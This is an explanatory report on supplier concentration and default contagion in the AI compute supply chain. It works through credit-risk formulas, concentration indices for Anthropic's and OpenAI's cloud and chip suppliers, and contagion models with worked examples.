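# Supplier concentration and default contagion in the AI compute supply chain

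## The companies in the chain and the basic ideas of credit risk

Supplier concentration is the degree to which a firm buys from only a few suppliers. Default contagion occurs when one firm's failure to pay its debts, or distress short of that, makes another firm more likely to fail. The link between the two firms may be an unpaid bill, a loan, a shareholding or a missed delivery. Economists and bank supervisors learned most of what they know about both subjects by studying manufacturers and banks. The same ideas apply to the industry that supplies computing power to AI developers (also called labs), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most advanced AI models.

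A lab needs very large numbers of accelerators, the specialised chips that carry out AI computation. It rents most of them from a handful of cloud companies, which depend on a few chip designers. Some of these suppliers have borrowed heavily to build what they rent out, and some own shares in the labs they supply. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to another. How likely stress is to spread between two particular companies depends on what the companies in the chain owe one another.

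### From the chip factory to the lab

The chain starts mostly in East Asia. Fabricators, above all TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture processors to other companies' designs, and memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply the fast memory that sits beside the processors. Companies further down the chain pay these suppliers for the chips and memory. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) noted that production at this stage is highly specialised and that a small number of companies dominate much of it, so a disruption could delay every later stage.

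Next come the accelerator designers. Nvidia is the largest, and AMD is its main direct rival. Google and Amazon design their own chips (TPUs and Trainium), and Broadcom helps to develop Google's. Designers supply accelerators to cloud companies and data centres in return for payment or a promise of payment. They can also own shares in their customers. At the start of 2026, Nvidia owned about 5% of CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. Nvidia also rents computing capacity from young cloud companies in which it has invested, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026).

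An accelerator needs a building, power and cooling, and the company that owns the building is often not the one that runs the chips. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the structure accounts for a quarter of the spending on a new data centre and the equipment inside for the rest. The owner provides space and power, and the cloud company pays rent under a long lease. The lease also helps the owner borrow, because lenders will advance money against a financially strong tenant's promise to pay. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle's commitment to lease a site in New Mexico helped the developers obtain roughly $18 billion in loans from about 20 banks.

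Cloud companies fall into two groups that differ in credit risk. Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other large businesses whose profits can carry a bad investment for some time. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius do little besides renting out accelerators, and they usually fund the business with borrowed money. AI labs pay both kinds of company for computing time. Some cloud companies also invest in the labs. Microsoft put money into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet put money into Anthropic, while each lab became a large customer of its backers. Labs can also hold stakes in their suppliers. OpenAI held a stake of roughly $350 million in CoreWeave, according to Global Finance, and AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD's shares at a nominal price.

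Labs sell access to their models to businesses and consumers. That revenue must eventually pay for the whole chain, and investors and lenders cover the gap until it does. The revenue is less secure than the bills it must cover. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found in the company's stock-market prospectus that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

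Banks, bondholders, insurers and private credit funds lend to companies at nearly every point in the chain. Private credit funds negotiate loans directly with borrowers and generally keep them until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues put outstanding private credit to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion in January 2026. Much of the newer borrowing goes through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that borrow money, buy a building or chips, and lease them to the firm that wants to use them. That firm's lease or guarantee supports the debt, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, calls this "shadow borrowing". The Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' total obligations, including such commitments, exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and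 Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

"Chain" is a simplification, because one company can fill several roles. Google designs accelerators, owns data centres, runs a cloud, holds shares in Anthropic and develops models that compete with Anthropic's. A lab that counts its suppliers by contract may count the same company several times.

### Probability, exposure and loss

Credit analysts break the risk of lending into three quantities. The probability of default is the chance that a firm fails to meet its debts within a stated period, usually a year. Exposure is the amount that a counterparty (the other side of the contract) stands to lose if that happens. Loss given default is the share of the claim that the creditor never gets back, after whatever it recovers from collateral or from a bankruptcy court. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

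expected loss = probability of default × exposure × loss given default

As an invented example, suppose a lab owes a neocloud $2 billion in unpaid bills. The lab has a 5% chance of defaulting within the year, and creditors would recover 40 cents on the dollar, so the loss given default is 60%. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2 billion × 0.60, or $60 million.

The $60 million is an average, and the neocloud will actually lose either nothing or $1.2 billion. Suppose the lab were replaced by a hundred customers that owed $20 million each, with the same 5% chance of default and 60% loss in a default, and that their defaults were independent. The expected loss would still be $60 million, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the outcome typically strays from that average, would fall from about $260 million to about $26 million. A supplier with thin reserves could survive with the hundred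 customers but fail with the one, and the expected loss doesn't show this difference.

The second case is reassuring only if the customers fail independently. A common shock, such as a slump in demand for AI, could cause many of them to fail at once, even if no customer's failure affected another. Contagion could do the same if one customer's failure damaged the next. Either way, the risk from a hundred small customers becomes more like the risk from one large customer.

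Most large computing contracts complicate the exposure term because they run for years and commit the customer to pay for capacity it has not yet used. A take-or-pay commitment is a minimum that the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If a lab commits to 100 million accelerator-hours a year at $3 an hour and uses only 60 million, it still owes $300 million. Kahn reported that much of what Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers works this way in substance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion. A take-or-pay clause turns the supplier's demand risk into credit risk, because the supplier is owed the minimum however little computing the lab wants but still depends on the lab being able to pay.

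A contract's headline value is usually a poor measure of exposure. A supplier whose customer defaults can rent the machines to someone else, so its loss is the rent it misses while they sit idle plus any drop in price. Termination rights reduce the exposure further. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay that amount over three years, at $1.25 billion a month once capacity is in place, but either party can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Only about three months of future fees, or $3.75 billion, are therefore committed at any moment.

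For some companies, credit default swap (CDS) prices give a running estimate of default risk. A CDS works like insurance on a firm's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the firm defaults. The CDS spread is the yearly premium as a share of the amount insured, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percent). At 300 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $300,000 a year. The spread roughly equals the yearly probability of default times the loss given default, so 300 basis points with a 60% loss implies a 5% chance of default, the same figure as in the neocloud example. This estimate tends to be too high because sellers also want compensation for bearing the risk. A CDS also covers only debt, so a lab that bought protection on its cloud supplier would receive money after a default but not replacement accelerators.

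### Cash in one direction, computing power in the other

In a computing contract, the lab owes its supplier money, and the supplier mostly owes the lab future capacity. If the lab defaults, the supplier loses the unpaid bills and the future payments, which it may have borrowed against. If the supplier fails, the lab has little cash to recover and can generally stop paying for hours it does not receive, but it loses computing power that its plans and customers depend on.

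The standard formula therefore fits the supplier's position better than the lab's, since an unpaid bill is an ordinary debt. For the lab, the nearest equivalent is the replacement cost, which is the market price of an accelerator-hour minus the contract price, times the hours still to be delivered. If the supplier fails with 100 million hours outstanding at $3 and the market price has risen to $4, replacing them costs the lab an extra $100 million. If the price has fallen to $2, the lab saves money. But this calculation assumes that the lab can buy 100 million hours elsewhere. In a shortage it may wait months for them, and the calculation leaves out the loss from any training run that doesn't happen as a result.

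The same asymmetry holds further up. A neocloud owes Nvidia money for chips on credit, and Nvidia owes the neocloud chips on order.

The exceptions are cases in which the lab has a claim to money or has paid some early. A lab that pays for capacity in advance becomes a creditor of its supplier for the part not yet delivered, and may have to wait with the other creditors if the supplier goes bankrupt. The same can happen with a deposit that the supplier holds as security. The other exception is promised financing, where a lab relies on its supplier for funds as well as machines. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's filings that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to repay later, with interest) in place of cash rent on chips. If Broadcom could not keep that promise while the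 lease continued, Anthropic would have to pay the rent in cash. Each note Broadcom accepts adds to what Anthropic owes it, so the arrangement increases each company's exposure to the other. Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money, which Rijo found to depend on milestones.

(The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" is a different matter: it concerns the US government's reliance on Anthropic's models, and has nothing to do with Anthropic's debts or its own suppliers.)

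### Insolvency, cash shortage and failure to deliver

A supplier's "failure" can mean insolvency or a cash shortage. A firm is insolvent when its debts exceed the value of its assets. It has a cash shortage, which economists call illiquidity, when it cannot pay a bill due today, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. A neocloud with good machines and good contracts could default because a loan came due when nobody would refinance it. This danger grows when debts and assets have different lifespans. The Bank of England pointed out in July that AI chips have short and uncertain useful lives, while most credit investors prefer to lend for longer. It also noted that hyperscalers increasingly need markets to keep refinancing them as their spare cash declines.

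Failure to deliver is the event that directly affects a lab, and it can happen without either of the others. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of Project Jupiter, its New Mexico data centre, a notice of force majeure, a legal ground for suspending obligations when events outside a party's control interfere with them. The notice reserved Oracle's right to delay lease payments. Local opposition had delayed the project, and the state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans. Nobody had defaulted, the notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle maintained that the project was on schedule. Even so, the cost of a CDS on Oracle's debt rose that day, Peck reported. A supplier in good financial health can also stop delivering, as SpaceX could by giving Anthropic its 90 days' notice.

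Insolvency can also leave delivery intact. If a neocloud fails, its data centres and chips still exist, and one specialist quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expected the business to be sold or change control, probably with new prices, rather than disappear. That seems right for a site that is already running, since lenders who take over working accelerators earn nothing by switching them off. It is much less reassuring for a lab whose capacity is still under construction, because the failed company still had to raise the money to finish it.

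## How dependent AI developers are on each supplier

How much a supplier's failure would hurt a lab depends partly on how much of the lab's computing power comes from that supplier. Economists summarise the spread of purchases with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the fraction of the lab's purchases that comes from the first supplier, s₂ the fraction from the second, and so on. A lab with one supplier has an index of 1, and a lab that buys equally from four has an index of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, which is the number of suppliers with equal shares that would produce the same index. A lab that makes 85% of its purchases from one supplier and 5% from each of three others has an effective number of only 1.4, even though it buys from four.

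Spreading purchases over more suppliers doesn't change the lab's expected loss but makes the loss vary less, as with the neocloud's hundred customers. Suppose each supplier has the same probability p of failing within a year, failures are independent, and the lab loses all the computing power a failed supplier provided. The variance of the loss is then p(1 − p) × HHI. If p is 5%, the standard deviation is 22% of the lab's computing power with one supplier and 11% with four equal ones.

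(Antitrust agencies use the same index with shares in percent, so that it runs up to 10,000, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. That threshold concerns the sellers in a whole market and is not a test of one buyer's purchases.)

### Anthropic's cloud suppliers

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives enough detail to work out the index for its largest cloud contracts. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, lists about $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The four add up to $389.9 billion, and their shares are 29%, 28%, 12% and 31%:

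HHI = 0.294² + 0.282² + 0.115² + 0.309² ≈ 0.27

The effective number of suppliers is therefore about 3.6, close to the maximum of four. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing and raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This changes the index by less than 0.001.

Anthropic's suppliers look well spread, but the result depends on which contracts are counted. Anthropic also has large contracts with two neoclouds, which the analyst Nick Patience puts at $34.9 billion with Lambda and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale. Including both raises the effective number of suppliers to 4.9, but this apparent gain in diversification comes from the contracts least certain to deliver anything. Lambda missed a deadline for leasing its site, which gives Anthropic the right to terminate, and Nscale has not yet found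 the financing its capacity depends on.

Anthropic's spending looks more concentrated when counted by the year instead of by the whole contract. Spread evenly over their terms, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). SpaceXAI's contracts are much shorter, and Zinner reports that they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. That gives SpaceXAI just over half of the annual total and lowers the effective number of suppliers to 2.8. Anthropic may well spend more than its minimums with the other three, so 2.8 is probably too low. Even so, the annual figures are a better guide than the contract totals to what Anthropic would lose next year if one supplier stopped delivering.

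Any such list is also incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the November version of the prospectus with the suppliers' own filings. It finds that Akamai, a network and cloud company, discloses a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus never mentions by name. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a $10 billion agreement with Volta, a start-up then seven months old. Adding contracts of this size to the list barely changes the index.

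### The same contracts further up the chain

Different cloud companies can rent out the same chips, so Anthropic's spending may be more concentrated among chip designers than among cloud companies. This estimate assumes that all of the Google spending goes on TPUs, all of the Amazon spending on Trainium, and all of the SpaceXAI and Microsoft spending on Nvidia GPUs. The prospectus confirms the chip type for SpaceXAI. The other assignments are simplifications, because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia chips. With the October figures, Nvidia GPUs account for 42% of the $389.9 billion, TPUs for 29% and Trainium for 28%. The index rises to 0.35, and the effective number of accelerator designers is 2.9.

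If Lambda and Nscale both supply Nvidia chips, adding these neocloud contracts raises Nvidia's share above half and lowers the effective number of chip designers to 2.6, even though the number of cloud suppliers goes up.

One tier further up, TSMC manufactures the main processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. If it makes all of the chips behind these contracts, its share is 100%, and the index and the effective number of fabricators are both 1. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would delay new capacity at all four cloud suppliers at once. Chips already installed would keep running, so a lab would lose expected growth in capacity rather than suffer an immediate outage.

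The variance formula can account for such shared dependence. If the failures of any two suppliers have a correlation of ρ, HHI becomes HHI + ρ(1 − HHI). With an invented correlation of 0.5, Anthropic's index of 0.27 becomes 0.64, and its 3.6 effective suppliers protect it only as much as 1.6 independent ones would. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is surely above zero because the suppliers share a fabricator and depend on the same demand for AI.

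The industry as a whole relies on a similarly narrow set of chip designers. Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest. These shares can change fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 70% of the capacity in place at any time is less than a year old, so a designer that increases its share of new sales soon increases its share of the total. Google's share seems to be growing this way. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, twice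 that of the previous quarter's shipments.

Fabrication is far more concentrated. TrendForce put TSMC at about 70% of all contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, against about 7% for Samsung, and estimates for the most advanced processes usually put TSMC near 90%. For the fast memory that accelerators need, Counterpoint Research gave SK Hynix 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, which works out to 2.2 effective suppliers. Both sets of figures are more than a year old. Memory shares in particular can shift as chip designers approve each producer's newest product, but three companies still make nearly all of this memory.

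### What the contracts bind each side to

A supplier's share of spending does not show whether the lab could leave it, or whether it could leave the lab. Zinner and Sean give these terms for Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
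| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As above, and Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

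The index above combines take-or-pay minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft with a maximum for SpaceXAI. The Google and Amazon minimums allow some adjustments. The SpaceXAI monthly rate has grown to two and a half times the rate Bloomberg reported in May, so the firm part of that amount will be about $9.3 billion once the initial periods are over.

Both kinds of contract have drawbacks for Anthropic. The long minimums tie it to suppliers it might later want to leave. SpaceXAI's 90-day clause lets Anthropic stop paying for machines it no longer needs, but it also lets SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, take back a large part of Anthropic's computing power within a few months. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) thinks Anthropic would drop the SpaceXAI capacity first, because it is expensive and Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term capacity as long-term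 capacity arrives. Cape Fear also notes that SpaceXAI could give notice months before most of the conditional replacement capacity is due.

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely, mostly because the reports count different things. Kahn counted $475 billion in cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds a $417 billion group of contracts to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves that TPU estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver and at what price. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) separately lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet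 started, both as of June 30, and about $245 billion of obligations added later. Some of the filing's measures overlap, so adding them up can count the same contract twice.

The $895.4 billion in the first amendment covers purchase commitments and leases of every kind that Anthropic had signed by early November. It includes $213.8 billion that depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or that one side can already terminate. The last figure before the company went public was $900.9 billion, for commitments that run to 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, so about half is due after 2030. The twelve-month figure is the most useful for judging Anthropic's ability to pay. None of these totals measures its dependence on suppliers, because they show what Anthropic must pay but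 little about how much working capacity each supplier provides.

### OpenAI's commitments

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's total computing commitments at $750 billion as of September 2026. The figures for each supplier come from separate announcements and press reports, and later amendments may have changed some of them. Oracle's contract is the largest, at about $300 billion over roughly five years, according to press reports in September 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. The following month it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which the two companies expanded in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years. CoreWeave said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion.

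These four come to about $710 billion. The index is 0.34 and the effective number of suppliers is 2.9, somewhat fewer than for Anthropic's four. The difference is larger among accelerator designers, one tier up. If the $100 billion Amazon expansion goes on Trainium and everything else on Nvidia chips, OpenAI has only 1.3 effective designers, against Anthropic's 2.9. This exaggerates OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia, because in October 2025 it also agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of chips that it is designing with Broadcom. The index excludes those deals because OpenAI announced them in gigawatts, without dollar values. Some of the chips may also go into data centres that the cloud contracts already cover.

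Several of these agreements have changed since OpenAI first signed them. Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which let it match any rival's offer. It gave up that right in the October 2025 agreement, and the Amazon contract followed within a week. The Broadcom plan ran into a financing problem, The Information reported, because Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. OpenAI's announcements generally give a value and a duration but not the kind of termination rights that Anthropic had to disclose, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $710 billion is a firm minimum.

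### Data suppliers and the break with Scale AI

Labs also buy data. Labelling firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to write, rank and correct the examples that models learn from, and publishers license their archives. These deals are small compared with the computing contracts. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth about $250 million over five years, according to press reports, and Google's agreement with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year.

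In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work at Meta. Scale's other customers now had a competitor as part-owner of their supplier, and it might learn from their orders what they were working on. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Less than a week later, OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale and said that this work had been shrinking for months. In July Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

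In this episode, labs replaced a labelling supplier within days or weeks. No lab reported that the change delayed a model, though labs would have little reason to publicise a delay. Replacement was easy because rival labelling firms already worked for the same labs and could recruit from the same pool of workers. The data that Scale had already delivered also remained usable. By contrast, a lab that rents computing power loses it on the day the supplier stops providing it.

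Licensed text is harder to replace in one respect, because a newspaper's archive has only one owner. But a model trained without that archive would probably be only slightly worse, so a lab can usually manage without it.

Scale's customers left because of a conflict of interest, even though the company was solvent and had just received a large investment. Anthropic has the same kind of conflict with its cloud suppliers. Forlini found a warning in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, may put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from what it buys. Google dropped Scale in similar circumstances, but Anthropic has signed with Google until 2033, most likely because it can't get that much computing power anywhere else.

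### Switching time and portability

The index gives the same value to a 30% share whether the lab could replace the supplier in a week or in a year. A rough correction is to estimate the computing time lost:

time lost = (share lost − share that other suppliers can absorb at once) × time to replace the rest

Suppose a cloud supplier that provides 30% of a lab's computing fails. If the lab's other suppliers can cover 5 percentage points of that immediately and replacing the rest takes a year, the lab loses 25% of a year's computing, or three months at full capacity. If a firm that provides 30% of the lab's labelling fails, and other firms can cover 20 points immediately and the rest after a month, the lab loses about three days' worth of labelling. These numbers are invented, but Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

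Fast growth makes losing a supplier somewhat less damaging. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If its capacity quadrupled each year along with its spending, and its other suppliers delivered on schedule, Anthropic could lose a quarter of its capacity and return to its previous level in about two and a half months. It would still be a quarter below its plan and would already have sold some of the missing capacity to customers.

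To replace a supplier, a lab also needs software that runs on the new supplier's machines. Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips each need their own low-level code, and a program tuned for one kind may run slowly or not at all on another until engineers rewrite parts of it. Anthropic has already done much of this work and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Forlini describes an "orchestration layer", software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip at one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers. Anthropic says that the system took years of investment, and that it lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. The company has also continued to add chip suppliers. It has an agreement for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

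The claim is strongest for bargaining and for problems with a single chip. A lab that can use several designs can turn down a bad price, and Liang (2026) argues in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that this is already affecting Nvidia. If a fault or shipping delay hit one design, Anthropic could send new work to the others, while a lab whose software ran only on Nvidia chips would have to wait for a fix or a delivery.

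Software that moves work between machines helps less when a whole supplier disappears, because it can only move work to machines that have room. Anthropic has few idle machines to fall back on. It says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

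Anthropic's third-quarter results give some idea of what replacement capacity costs at short notice. The company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Rijo reports that Anthropic named this and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations as the main reasons for its $567 million operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Anthropic was adding capacity, not replacing a failed supplier, so it could choose what to buy. A lab that had just lost a major supplier would have less bargaining power.

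The benefit also differs between training and serving. Customers' requests are separate, so a lab can send each to whatever chip is free. Training a large model uses many thousands of chips of the same kind together for weeks, and moving a run partway through is much harder. Anthropic still described Amazon's cloud as its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor. Its training may therefore be more concentrated than its overall spending.

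### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and operate. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first site opened in 2026 and that the prospectus names the data-centre developer Fluidstack as a provider. Forlini puts the rent over a five-year lease at $125.2 billion before interest.

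Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". It commits first to the building and the power, which take longest to arrange, and chooses the chips later. This keeps more than one chip supplier in contention until late in the process, but only if the building's power and cooling suit the chips it eventually picks.

Direct leasing removes the cloud company's power to put its own models first, but Anthropic now depends on Broadcom for leased equipment, on developers to finish the buildings, and on power suppliers. Some of the power contracts last 20 years, with take-or-pay payments and no cap on the fuel costs passed on to Anthropic. The Broadcom leases run for five years, so Anthropic could replace its chips several times while still bound to the original site.

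## How a lab's failure to pay would spread to its suppliers

Suppliers count on the minimum payments that labs owe them. Several have borrowed money or signed long leases of their own because they expect this income. If a lab stopped paying, these suppliers could be unable to pay their lenders and landlords.

### A default rate that jumps

Credit analysts often describe a firm by its default intensity, which is the yearly rate at which firms like it default. With a constant intensity λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt), so an intensity of 2% means a 9.5% chance of default within five years. In earlier models of this kind, the intensities of two firms could rise together only because of a common shock, such as a recession. Jarrow and Yu (2001), in *Counterparty Risk and the Pricing of Defaultable Securities*, added a direct link between firms. For a cloud company whose main customer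 is a lab, the simplest version is:

cloud's default intensity = b while the lab is paying, and b + j after the lab defaults

Suppose the cloud's baseline default intensity b is 2% a year, the lab's default would raise it by j = 20 percentage points, and the lab's own default intensity is 5% a year. The link to the lab then raises the cloud's chance of default from 2.0% to 2.4% over one year, and from 9.5% to 17.1% over five. The effect grows because the lab has more time to default and the cloud has more time to follow it. An investor who finances a data centre for 15 years therefore has to consider the lab's default risk, which a bank lending to the cloud for one year can almost ignore.

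To keep the math manageable, Jarrow and Yu divide firms into primary ones, whose default intensities depend only on the wider economy, and secondary ones, whose intensities also depend on whether the primary firms have defaulted. A default by the lab can therefore raise the cloud provider's intensity, but not the reverse. The model also takes the size of the jump as given. No lab with contracts of this size has defaulted, so any value of j for a company such as OpenAI is a guess.

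### Working out who gets paid

A different model follows the money itself. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, consider a group of firms that owe one another money, all due at the same time. Each firm pays the smaller of two amounts:

payment = min(what the firm owes, its own cash + what other firms pay it)

A firm that can't pay its debts in full hands over everything it has, and its creditors share it in proportion to their claims. Its shareholders get nothing until the creditors are paid in full.

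In a simple example, a lab has 60 and owes a cloud company 100. The cloud company has 10 of its own and owes its lenders 80. The lab pays 60, which gives the cloud company 70. It pays all 70 to its lenders, who lose 10. If the lab had paid in full, the cloud company would have had 30 left for its shareholders. The lab's shortfall of 40 therefore costs the cloud company's shareholders 30 and its lenders 10.

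The result depends heavily on how much money the cloud has of its own. It also depends on bankruptcy costs, such as legal fees, hurried sales and customers who leave. The last column of this table assumes that bankruptcy destroys 20% of whatever the cloud has when it fails:

| Cloud's own money | Cloud's total after the lab pays 60 | Lenders' loss without bankruptcy costs | Lenders' loss with bankruptcy costs |
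|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 24 |
| 19 | 79 | 1 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Without bankruptcy costs, the cloud's lenders lose one unit for each unit of capital the cloud lacks. With these costs, a cloud that is one unit short goes bankrupt and its lenders lose 16.8. The lab's bankruptcy costs can also bring down a cloud that would otherwise have survived. If the lab's bankruptcy destroys 20% of its 60, the lab pays only 48. A cloud with 20 of its own then has 68 and fails too, and its lenders lose 25.6 after its own bankruptcy costs. Rogers and Veraart (2013) extended the Eisenberg-Noe model to include such costs in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*.

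In a simple chain, one can work out the payments in order, starting with the lab. That is impossible when debts run in a circle, because each payment depends on the others. Suppose there are no bankruptcy costs and the cloud also owes the lab 20, perhaps as a refund for capacity the lab paid for in advance. The cloud's debts are now 100, and one-fifth of anything it pays goes to the lab. The two payments must satisfy:

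lab's payment = 60 + 0.2 × cloud's payment

cloud's payment = 10 + lab's payment

In the solution, the lab pays 77.5 and the cloud pays 87.5. Of the cloud's payment, 17.5 goes back to the lab and the lenders get 70, the same amount they got before. The circular debt makes both payments larger but adds no money from outside. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

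Their model fits an unpaid bill well but a long computing contract less well, because most of what a lab has promised to pay is not yet due. It is more realistic to apply the model to one year at a time and compare the cloud provider's income from customers with the rent and interest it owes that year.

### What happened to the suppliers of bankrupt companies

Investors expect suppliers to suffer when a large customer fails. Listed American companies must report any customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. *Inter-firm Linkages and the Wealth Effects of Financial Distress along the Supply Chain* (Hertzel, Li, Officer and colleagues, 2008) used these reports to find the suppliers and customers of companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1978 and 2004. The suppliers' shares underperformed the market both when the company's distress first became apparent and around the filing.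 The customers' shares showed no comparable loss on average. Suppliers lost more when the bankrupt company's competitors also lost value, so investors were probably reacting in part to bad news about the whole industry.

*Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk* (Jorion and Zhang, 2009) uses court lists to identify the largest unsecured creditors in about 250 American bankruptcies between 1999 and 2005. When the bankruptcies became public, the creditors' share prices fell and their CDS spreads rose. The creditors were also more likely to get into financial difficulty later. Industrial companies suffered more than banks and other financial creditors, most likely because they lost a customer as well as the money they were owed.

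In *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (2015), Jacobson and von Schedvin studied actual failures rather than market prices, using Swedish records of what bankrupt firms owed their suppliers between 2007 and 2011. The larger a supplier's loss, the more likely it was to go bankrupt too. Both unpaid bills and lost sales contributed. Most of these firms were small and had fewer ways to raise cash than a hyperscaler, so the result applies better to a young neocloud than to Amazon.

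The supplier's loss also depends on whether the customer failed because it had too much debt or because few people wanted what it sold. Kolay, Lemmon and Tashjian (2016), in *Spreading the Misery?*, found that suppliers lost mainly when the customer's business was in trouble, and lost more when the customer was hard to replace. A customer with a healthy business usually reorganises its debts and keeps buying.

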